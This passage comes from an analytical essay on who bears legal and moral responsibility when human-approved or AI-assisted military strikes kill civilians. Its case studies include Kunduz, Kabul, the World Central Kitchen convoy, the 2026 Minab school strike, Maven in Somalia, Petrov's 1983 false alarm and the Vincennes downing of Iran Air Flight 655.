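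The officers in Gaza who approved Lavender's names had little evidence of their own, but at Kunduz the evidence existed, and the staff at Bagram only had to compare two sets of numbers. Computers do that better than tired people in a hurry. One of the military's remedies was to load the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages from the ground. Having the list on board would probably have saved more lives than requiring another person's approval.

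The case also gives some support to Heller's low opinion of human judgement, because by the time the crew fired, the machine was pointing to the right building and the people overrode it. They had some reason to distrust it, since it had just directed them to a field. A weapon that followed the coordinates would have hit either the field or the intended target. One that searched for a building matching a description might have made the crew's mistake, with nobody on board to question why the coordinates pointed elsewhere.

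### Sixteen penalties and no trial

Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the American investigation. Their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence. Campbell approved the report on 21 November 2015 and announced its main findings four days later. By then, the people most closely involved had been suspended from their duties. CENTCOM (2016) released a redacted version on 29 April, almost seven months after the attack.

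The investigators identified 16 service members whose conduct might warrant discipline. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016), they included a two-star general, the gunship's crew and Army special forces personnel. One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six received counselling and two had to retrain. Boards also reviewed whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification.

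Eckel (2016) reported in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* that nobody faced a court martial. Campbell had concluded that some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But CENTCOM said that "war crimes" typically refers to intentional acts, and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. The senior commanders chose administrative penalties because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed to them. CENTCOM pointed out that a reprimand can still prevent an officer's promotion or lead to dismissal from the service.

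MSF called the penalties "out of proportion" to the deaths and the destruction of a protected hospital, according to BuzzFeed News' *No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing*. MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, told reporters it was "incomprehensible" that nobody had called off the attack. Courthouse News quoted Amnesty International's long-standing concerns about the Pentagon's record of policing itself. The Pentagon had rejected calls for an independent inquiry.

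The penalties matched the control people had better than the scapegoating objection would predict. The crew could have held fire when the coordinates and the description disagreed, and had more time than either Patriot battery. The ground commander could have declined to request an attack on a building he couldn't see. Both had real control, though exhaustion and broken equipment reduced it. In the sorting used for the Patriot cases, they therefore belong closer to the F-16 pilot who bombed Canadian troops than to the crew that shot down the Tornado. The 16 also included a general, so blame was not limited to the people who fired.

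It is harder to tell whether the people with the most control received the heaviest penalties, because CENTCOM withheld the names and didn't match most of the penalties to jobs in its announcement. The staff at Bagram arguably had the best chance to prevent the attack, since they had the no-strike list and the target's coordinates, though only a minute to compare them. Campbell also blamed the planning and approval process in Kunduz and the lack of a single system for checking targets against the list. Senior officers are usually responsible for such things. Campbell was the most senior of them in Afghanistan, and he decided the penalties for 12 of the 16.

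Being able to identify the decision-makers had some benefits. Investigators could ask the crew what they had believed and why, and so learned that they had trusted a verbal description over a coordinate. More than 9,000 personnel had received further training by the end of November 2015, and MSF was given details for contacting the American command centre directly. The United States made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Some of this would have been possible after an attack by an autonomous weapon, but investigators could not have learned from a log why a person ignored the evidence in front of them.

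### Kabul and the World Central Kitchen convoy

Two later strikes, both with people making the decisions, led to very different penalties.

| Strike | Killed | Penalties announced | Time from strike to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, October 2015 | 42 | 16 people, all administrative | Almost 7 months |
| Kabul, August 2021 | 10 | None | About 15 weeks |
| World Central Kitchen, Gaza, April 2024 | 7 | 2 officers dismissed, 3 commanders reprimanded | 4 days |

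In Kabul, American drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before the strike because they suspected its driver was preparing a bombing for the Islamic State. The dead included the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and seven children. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law of war, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced it would not punish anyone. The people who approved this strike had far more time than a Patriot crew, so a lack of time can't explain why they escaped punishment.

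In Gaza, Israeli drones hit three cars of the charity World Central Kitchen one after another, although the charity had told the military about its journey. The Israeli military concluded that officers had wrongly identified a gunman and broken its procedures. It dismissed a colonel and a major, and reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and the southern region.

The finding that officers had broken procedures partly explains why Israel punished people when the Pentagon did not. Politics probably mattered too. Six of the seven aid workers were foreigners, including three Britons, and Israel's allies demanded answers at once, whereas the victims in Kabul were Afghans whose government had just collapsed. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that knowing who approved a strike makes punishment possible, but not likely or consistent. Dismissing officers within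 four days could also be unfair to them if investigators haven't had time to find out who else contributed to the error.

### The responsibility of the state

The law has separate rules for states, individuals and commanders, and a human approver matters to each of them differently.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. A victim's government would have to show that the conduct was the state's and that it violated an obligation, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. It generally would not have to prove that anyone intended harm. The Americans' own investigators found that those who requested the Kunduz strike and those who carried it out had not taken appropriate steps to verify the target, which is strong evidence of a breach.

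Requiring a human approver adds little to state responsibility, because when an army launches an autonomous weapon, the attack is normally the army's conduct whether or not anyone approved the particular target. The main weakness of state responsibility is that it is hard to enforce. Victims usually can't sue a foreign state over a wartime attack, and the United States makes condolence payments to express sympathy, without admitting legal liability.

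### Criminal guilt and honest mistakes

To convict an individual of a war crime, prosecutors must prove both a prohibited act, such as directing an attack at a hospital, and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Heller cites a commentary on the statute that discusses almost exactly what happened at Kunduz. According to the commentary, a person who doesn't realise that a building is a hospital lacks the mental element of the crime of attacking one.

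The main dispute is over recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification. Negligence, by contrast, means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness was enough to convict someone of unlawful attacks on civilians. Customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states, therefore seems to go further than the Rome Statute, at least sometimes. Bo reads the International Criminal Court's case law as requiring direct intent for crimes of this kind, but expects the law to move towards standards based on knowledge and risk as armies use more AI.

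Heller argues that an honest mistake rules out even recklessness, so a soldier who destroys an ambulance he genuinely took for a tank is not a war criminal, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. This is right when the soldier has no doubts, but someone can believe a target is probably lawful and still know there is a serious chance it isn't. If a crew member on the gunship had thought "this may be the wrong building" and fired anyway, a court that accepted recklessness might have convicted. The investigators found fixation rather than conscious doubt, which sounds more like negligence, but no independent court tested that finding.

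An approver who makes an honest mistake can't be guilty of a war crime, but a state can still make carelessness by its own soldiers a crime. American military law does this with offences that require only neglect, such as dereliction of duty. The commanders could have sent some of these cases to a court martial, but chose not to.

Software with a known error rate makes the question of risk harder. Suppose an officer approves 50 names without adding any useful check, and each name has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. The officer can honestly believe that each man is probably a militant while being almost certain that at least one is not. Criminal law usually considers each attack separately, and under a strict test of intent the officer would probably be innocent of all 50. Under a recklessness test, a court would have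 to decide whether a 10% chance of killing the wrong man was justified each time.

The officer could reply that superiors had set the error rate and told staff to accept it. This good reply makes the people who adopted the list more obvious defendants, because they knew the rate, could have ordered better checks, and accepted the risk for thousands of people at once.

### When commanders are responsible for subordinates

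Command responsibility allows a court to convict a superior for a crime he didn't order. According to Heller, the superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, must have had the required awareness, and must have failed to prevent or punish it. A military commander meets the awareness requirement if he should have known about the crime, while a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded clear information.

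The doctrine also requires a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. If the crew at Kunduz committed no war crime, their superiors could not be guilty under it, however badly they had organised the operation. The general among the 16 could receive an administrative penalty because such penalties don't depend on a subordinate's crime.

An approval rule can therefore make it harder to hold a superior responsible. When a commander sends out an autonomous weapon, prosecutors can treat the launch as the commander's own act and ask what he knew about the weapon and the area. When an approver authorises each strike, prosecutors would naturally examine the approver's state of mind instead. If the approver was honestly mistaken, there may be no crime for which a superior can be responsible, even if the superior allowed only 20 seconds for each decision. Prosecutors could still charge the superior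 directly, but they would then have to prove the superior's own guilty knowledge.

### Heller and Bo on doing without an approver

Heller thinks courts can hold people responsible for what autonomous weapons do, even if nobody approves the strike at the moment of firing. An operator or programmer who deliberately uses such a weapon to kill civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle, and the order or the code will probably leave a trace. Proving that someone merely knew of a risk is harder, but that is a common problem in criminal trials. A weapon's unpredictability becomes less of an excuse over time, because an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has attacked civilians can hardly claim that nobody could have known of the risk.

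Critics warn that everyone involved may blame someone else, which they call the problem of "many hands". Heller replies that involving more people can make a conviction easier. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police. The officer who launched it did not know about the defect, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That is doubtful, because a person can normally aid a crime only if someone else commits one, and the officer has not. Prosecutors might argue that the programmer committed the crime through the innocent officer, but they would probably need to prove that the programmer meant the police to die or was almost certain that they would.

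Heller applies the same reasoning to commanders. At the Yugoslav tribunal, judges in the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić held that prosecutors need not name the subordinates who committed a crime if they can show that the culprits were in a unit under the commander's control. Heller concludes that a gap unique to autonomous weapons would arise only when the guilty person was unknown and outside every chain of command. He accepts that nobody would be criminally responsible for an unforeseeable error. But soldiers make such errors too, so he considers it more important whether autonomous weapons would make them more often.

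In 2022 Bo wrote a study of responsibility for autonomous weapons with Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin for SIPRI. Heller quotes it on both sides of the argument. It supports his view that digital logs could help investigators, and reports that many states want military AI to be traceable. But it holds that nobody can be criminally responsible for a weapon's unpredictable behaviour, because intent and knowledge require the ability to foresee it. It also reports an argument that autonomous weapons could be more prone to accidents because of hacking, software errors and unexpected interactions with their surroundings. Heller complains that such arguments leave out human limitations.

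Bo, in her reply to Heller, agrees that a gap already exists for mistakes in war, but objects to treating it as inevitable. Courts hear few of these cases partly because the law focuses on intended harm, and partly because governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm. She quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone in a targeting process can find someone else to blame. The analyst thinks the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, while the commander trusted the analyst's intelligence. Similarly, at Kunduz, the ground commander relied on the Afghans, the crew relied on the description it received, and the staff at Bagram assumed the troops below were in danger.

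Bo also cites the idea of a "forced error", a mistake a person makes but that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. The Tornado shootdown comes close to being one, but the Kunduz strike doesn't quite fit because the crew had the correct coordinates before they fired. If courts punish the last person to make an error without asking what led to it, approvers could become moral crumple zones.

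As people's role in targeting shrinks to supervision, Bo expects prosecutors to focus on failures to supervise and on whether the harm was foreseeable. But no court has yet tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting. Judges may blame operators for taking known risks, or treat the commander as responsible for everything. Prosecutors could also struggle to prove what caused the harm if nobody can explain why the software chose a target.

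Heller is right that a court doesn't need an approver to convict someone who meant to kill civilians, and an approver wouldn't help to convict anyone of an honest mistake. An approver is most useful in the cases between these, because prosecutors can ask what a particular person knew about a particular target. If the approver of the truck beside the farmhouse saw children climbing out of it and authorised the strike anyway, that is evidence of guilt in a way that a commander's general knowledge of farms in the area is not. Prosecutors would need a record of what was on the screen and how long the approver looked, since the word "approved" in a log is equally consistent with malice, carelessness and a reasonable mistake.

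Bo is more convincing about who should answer for the mistakes that remain. A wider recklessness rule could make it easier to convict approvers, who would often be the easiest people to find. A fair rule would have to cover the officers who knew the software's error rate and decided how much time and evidence an approver would get.

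## The Minab school strike of 2026: approved by people, but who has answered for it?

The deadliest recent case centers on senior officers who accept a risk on behalf of everyone below them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in the country's south. American officers had approved the target with the help of a decision support system, so a mandatory approval rule would have allowed the strike.

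### The strike and the death toll

Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school had heard that war had begun and were sending the children home when the first missile hit between 11:15 and 11:30 a.m. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in wars, collected accounts from parents, many of whom had half an hour or less to fetch their children. A teacher who survived said the second missile came less than a minute after the first. Other accounts, including a legal analysis by Orenstein (2026), report three missiles.

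Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official figure from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Airwars, which looks for independent sources before adding anyone to its minimum count, has since named 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, and may have mistaken the old total of 168 for the number of children. The true number is probably close to 157.

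Amnesty International concluded from video and missile remnants that the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, a precision-guided missile that only American forces used in this war. It also found that the school had been hit individually, during an attack on 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school was therefore probably hit because somebody had made it a target, not because a missile meant for the compound went astray.

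The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars. Almost everything the public knows about the Pentagon's findings comes from unnamed officials. The officials agree that the military used outdated intelligence, and commercial satellite images support this, but their accounts of who ignored which warning are harder to check.

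### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as part of one compound. The Washington Post (2026) found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings, but American databases still listed the site as military. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, produced the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

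At least one person had noticed the change. In 2019 an analyst recorded the walls and entrances in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who prepared the target list. This account comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline goes further than the findings, which list reliance on AI as one of several failures. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, also describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

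Officers also had a more general warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the CNN reporter Cohen recounts that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

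Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had already cut its teams specialising in protecting civilians by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. ProPublica links the cuts to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision to make "lethality" a top priority. A full team's job would have included finding this kind of mistake, though it might still have missed one school among so many targets.

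American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, roughly three times the daily average over the first 38 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in those 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Officers could work at that speed partly because of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that military staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, and it uses Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents.

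Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed to the target list. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. This matters less for Minab than for a moving target, because the compound had probably been on a human-made list for more than ten years. The case against Maven is better supported on speed than on its contribution to the target list.

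Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but that it didn't for Minab. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of repeated alerts. The alerts may have been in a different program, or senior commanders may have seen them while the staff who finalised the list did not. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. Experiments on whether people follow a machine's advice don't test this form of automation bias, because the machine in those experiments always gives advice.

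### Who could have refused

Several groups of people had a chance to stop the strike. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, describe the usual procedure for a fixed target. Analysts compile a list over many years, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders then approve the strikes. Nobody has published a record showing that each step took place for Minab, so some entries in the table are inferences from this procedure.

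| Who | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who maintained the database | Images showed a school, and one analyst noticed | Years | Could seek a correction, but the note went to the wrong system |
| Military lawyers | Probably only the outdated entry | Probably enough before the war | Could object to a target they knew was a school |
| Staff who reviewed targets just before the strike | The outdated entry, perhaps with a recent image | Very little on the first day | Could ask for a closer look |
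| Senior commanders | Warnings that the intelligence was old, but apparently not that this site was a school | Little, because of the pace of the assault | Could postpone a target |

The staff who reviewed the target in the last hours gave something close to nominal approval. Albergotti's experts say that reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have asked for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. But unless they compared old and new pictures themselves, they had little reason to suspect an anomaly. If the Pentagon punished one of these reviewers for missing the school and did nothing more, it would be scapegoating that reviewer.

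If CNN's account is right, the senior commanders had a real veto. They could have held back every target with old intelligence until somebody had looked at a recent image. In the veto model used for Lavender, this would have raised the detection rate across the whole list. Commanders might say in their defence that the warnings were too general to be useful, because if hundreds of entries carried the same alert, it would hardly help anyone identify the school. But they didn't need to know which entry was a school to order these checks. At half an hour each, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. The walls had been there for about a decade, so analysts could have done this work before the war.

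Another possible defence, that the opening day of a war is the worst time to wait, is a good reason to attack missiles quickly but a poor reason to attack a separate building without finding out what it was. Missiles that survive that day can sink ships, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. But experts told The Washington Post that a school does not become a lawful target because it is next to a military compound, or even inside one.

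It is harder to judge how free the commanders were to use their authority. They were carrying out an order for an extensive assault, and a report that the target list was not ready would have been unwelcome. Cohen recalls what happened to General Jeffrey Kruse, the DIA's director, after the agency assessed in 2025 that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, contradicting President Trump. Hegseth and the White House were angry, and Kruse later lost his job. Even so, the commanders had far more control than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

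At Minab, a senior officer could have refused the strike simply by taking the system's own alerts seriously, whereas an operator would have needed a lucky guess. Yet people who argue about human approval usually picture the operator. A rule requiring someone to authorise each strike would not have helped unless it also required that person to resolve the alerts first.

### The early blame

Trump first blamed Iran. In *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, Lowell traces this to an early intelligence assessment that the missile was Iranian, which officials dismissed almost immediately. An American official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit.

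By 11 March officials were telling The New York Times that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. They thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and attributed the strike to a common human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

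Albergotti is probably right that software could have caught the error. Comparing the target coordinates with a list of schools would have been enough, much as an automatic check against the no-strike list could have saved the hospital in Kunduz. But this early account blamed thousands of people, which amounts to blaming nobody in particular, and it left out the commanders who approved the strikes. It also looks unfair to the analysts, since Bloomberg has now reported that one of them had seen the changes seven years earlier.

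Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI carried it into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. The point about verification is incomplete, because software that turns hours of work into minutes could also give staff more time to check each target. They lose that time when commanders use it all to attack more targets, a choice that Maven made possible and that commanders seem to have made on 28 February.

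Palantir rejected any blame, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first point is fair, because the company did not write the entry for Minab, but the second is more doubtful. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so using old data without a warning would be a preventable failure to configure the system. It is unclear whether Palantir or the military chose the settings.

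### The unpublished inquiry

In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigation would include interviews with everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since then.

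The military also skipped a standard step. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant intelligence to explain what happened. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered that stage by early July, and they called this omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

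To explain both delays, an official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of people. This is plausible, given the history of the database entry. But one of Cohen's sources said the two reviews could have happened at the same time, and described the Pentagon as "in damage control" after the trouble over the nuclear assessment.

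Secrecy also made it harder to avoid similar mistakes. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used that information. People across a large force can stop an error from recurring, as they did with Patriot, only if someone tells them what went wrong.

On 24 June Trump said of the missile, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. More than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings on 13 July, and a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

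Erfan also reports that, according to the UN, the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Any commander's criminal guilt would depend on what they knew. Unlike the gunship crew at Kunduz, an officer who overrides an explicit warning that the intelligence is old may have knowingly taken a risk, which is closer to recklessness. The strongest evidence would be a record of who saw the warnings and when, and the unpublished report may contain one.

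Press reports up to the autumn of 2026 do not name anyone who approved the target, or mention any reprimand, dismissal or trial over the strike. Within seven months of the Kunduz strike, which killed less than a third as many people, the military had disciplined 16 people and released a redacted report. So far, nobody has been scapegoated for Minab or made to answer for it. Officials blamed human error in general, Palantir pointed to the data, and an analyst's correction was in the wrong system. The people who approved the strike are in principle the easiest to hold responsible, but the public cannot question them without knowing who they are.

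### What has changed in targeting

The clearest reported change is to the software. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag errors that people missed. These functions could have caught the mistake at Minab if they had compared the old entry with recent images or found the analyst's note in the other system. Searching only the main database would have turned up the same wrong description.

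A better alert also helps only if people act on it. CNN's sources say alerts already existed and commanders ignored them, while Bloomberg's say staff trusted Maven to catch stale data. More capable checks may increase that trust. Patriot's Weapon Safe feature waits for a crew's consent. Maven could similarly block any target with outdated intelligence until a named officer has examined a recent image and recorded why the strike should go ahead. None of the published accounts describes such a block.

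Changes elsewhere have mostly gone the other way. In March, before the inquiry had reported, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The Civilian Protection Center still had only nine staff in July. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon had also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans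 can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Maven's first years in Somalia

Maven had helped American forces find targets for more than eight years before Minab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation based partly on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, examines its early use. One case comes from the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who said he had been going home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

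Here too a person gave the order. The software could draw the commander's attention to a vehicle, but finding a vehicle doesn't establish that the people inside are fighters. Shabibi doesn't report what other evidence the commander had.

The study mainly concerns Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 and people continued to approve the strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of that date.

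| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The Intercept published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a title that suggests AI caused the deaths, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and a higher rate per strike for the other 19. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. By a rough calculation, a difference this large would appear about one time in four even if the true share had stayed the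 same.

Maven might have caused the increase in strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and find them faster. But the Trump administration changed several other things at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, it declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". It loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths without any AI, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from Maven's. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed.

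The quality of the early software does little to settle the question. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. But the developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have worked better there.

The figures also cannot show that Maven protected civilians, which its advocates claim it did. A convincing test would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same period and under the same approval rules. Only the Pentagon could supply the data, and it rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

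## Stanislav Petrov and Iran Air Flight 655: whether a human decision slows escalation

The American military built Maven to find targets faster, but some decisions to use force are safer when they are slow. Hitting the wrong farmhouse kills the people inside, while hitting a nuclear-armed rival's warship could kill many more people if the rival retaliates. Supporters of mandatory approval argue that it makes such escalation less likely, and the ICRC also worries that autonomous weapons could escalate conflicts.

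### How approval might slow a crisis

The simplest argument that human approval slows escalation is that people respond more slowly than machines. Suppose two navies face each other, and each side's weapons answer an attack within two seconds. After the first shot, they could fire 150 replies in five minutes, probably before either government knew anything had happened. If someone on each side took a minute to approve each reply, there would be five. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outruns human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". Slower replies help only if people use the time to find out what is happening or to contact the other side, since otherwise the same shots are fired later.

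Requiring human approval also gives someone a chance to doubt an alarm, assuming they have some reason for doubt besides a hunch and superiors who will tolerate a refusal.

The hardest part of the argument to assess is how human approval affects the enemy's thinking. If a rival knows that your weapons never fire without a person's consent, it can assume an attack was deliberate and treat a lull as a possible offer to talk. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird warns that autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat such a lull as a chance to attack. But the rival can't see whether a person approved an attack, so it has to take your word for it. Knowing that a person chose the attack could also make the rival angrier, since a malfunction is easier to forgive.

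Laird describes two other dangers that an approval rule would do less to reduce. A state that fears a sudden attack at machine speed may strike first, and an approval rule would reassure it only if it believed the rule was in force. Russia might also mistake a conventional attack for an attempt to disable its nuclear forces. In Laird's example, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive back an invasion, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same equipment. Russia would have much the same reason to worry even if a person had approved every target.

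### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. They then reported four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for monitoring the early-warning satellites and telling his superiors about any attack. He had no authority to order a launch, which was a decision for the Soviet leadership, whose strategy was to retaliate as soon as it had warning of an attack.

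The alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet leaders suspected at the time that the United States was preparing a surprise attack.

Petrov concluded that the alarm was false. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles seemed too few. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had found nothing after several minutes, although they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. He had no direct way to confirm that he was right. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false or did not pass it on. Investigators later found that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

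Petrov's superiors praised him at first and promised him a reward, but they also questioned him intensely and reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log. The reward never came. Petrov thought this was because the false alarm had embarrassed influential scientists and senior officers, who would have had to be punished if he were honoured. The military moved him to a less sensitive post, and he retired early, though he said nobody had forced him out. He later had a nervous breakdown.

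Petrov's story is good evidence that a person can stop a machine's error from spreading. He knew something about how a real attack would look and was willing to act on it. His story is weaker evidence that he prevented a nuclear war, because nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought such a report could have made them more belligerent. But they might also have waited for the radars, which would have shown nothing.

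Petrov was also not the kind of approver a mandatory approval rule requires. If he had passed on the alarm and the leadership had ordered a launch ten minutes later, people would have approved a nuclear attack because of a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. The safeguard that worked that night was a sceptical person checking the information before it reached those who could order a launch. The analyst who noticed the school at Minab had a similar role, but the analyst's correction never reached the commanders.

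### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, Captain William Rogers of the American cruiser *Vincennes* also had to judge an alarm, but unlike Petrov, he had the authority to fire. The *Vincennes* was in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War, and had followed Iranian gunboats into Iranian waters and was fighting them after they fired warning shots near its helicopter. At 10:17 local time, an Iran Air airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, with Rogers's authorisation, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died, including 65 children.

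The American military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the mistake using data recorded by the ship's Aegis air defence system. The airliner sent out a civilian identification code throughout its flight. But a sailor checking the code forgot to reset the range of his equipment and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. He also missed it in the flight schedule, because the plane had left 27 minutes late, the room was dark and the crew were confused about time zones.

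The ship sent ten radio warnings. Seven were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The other three gave a speed of 350 knots, but the pilots' instruments would have shown about 300, so the pilots may not have realized the warnings were for them. Investigators from the UN's civil aviation agency concluded that the pilots probably thought the warnings were for an Iranian patrol plane.

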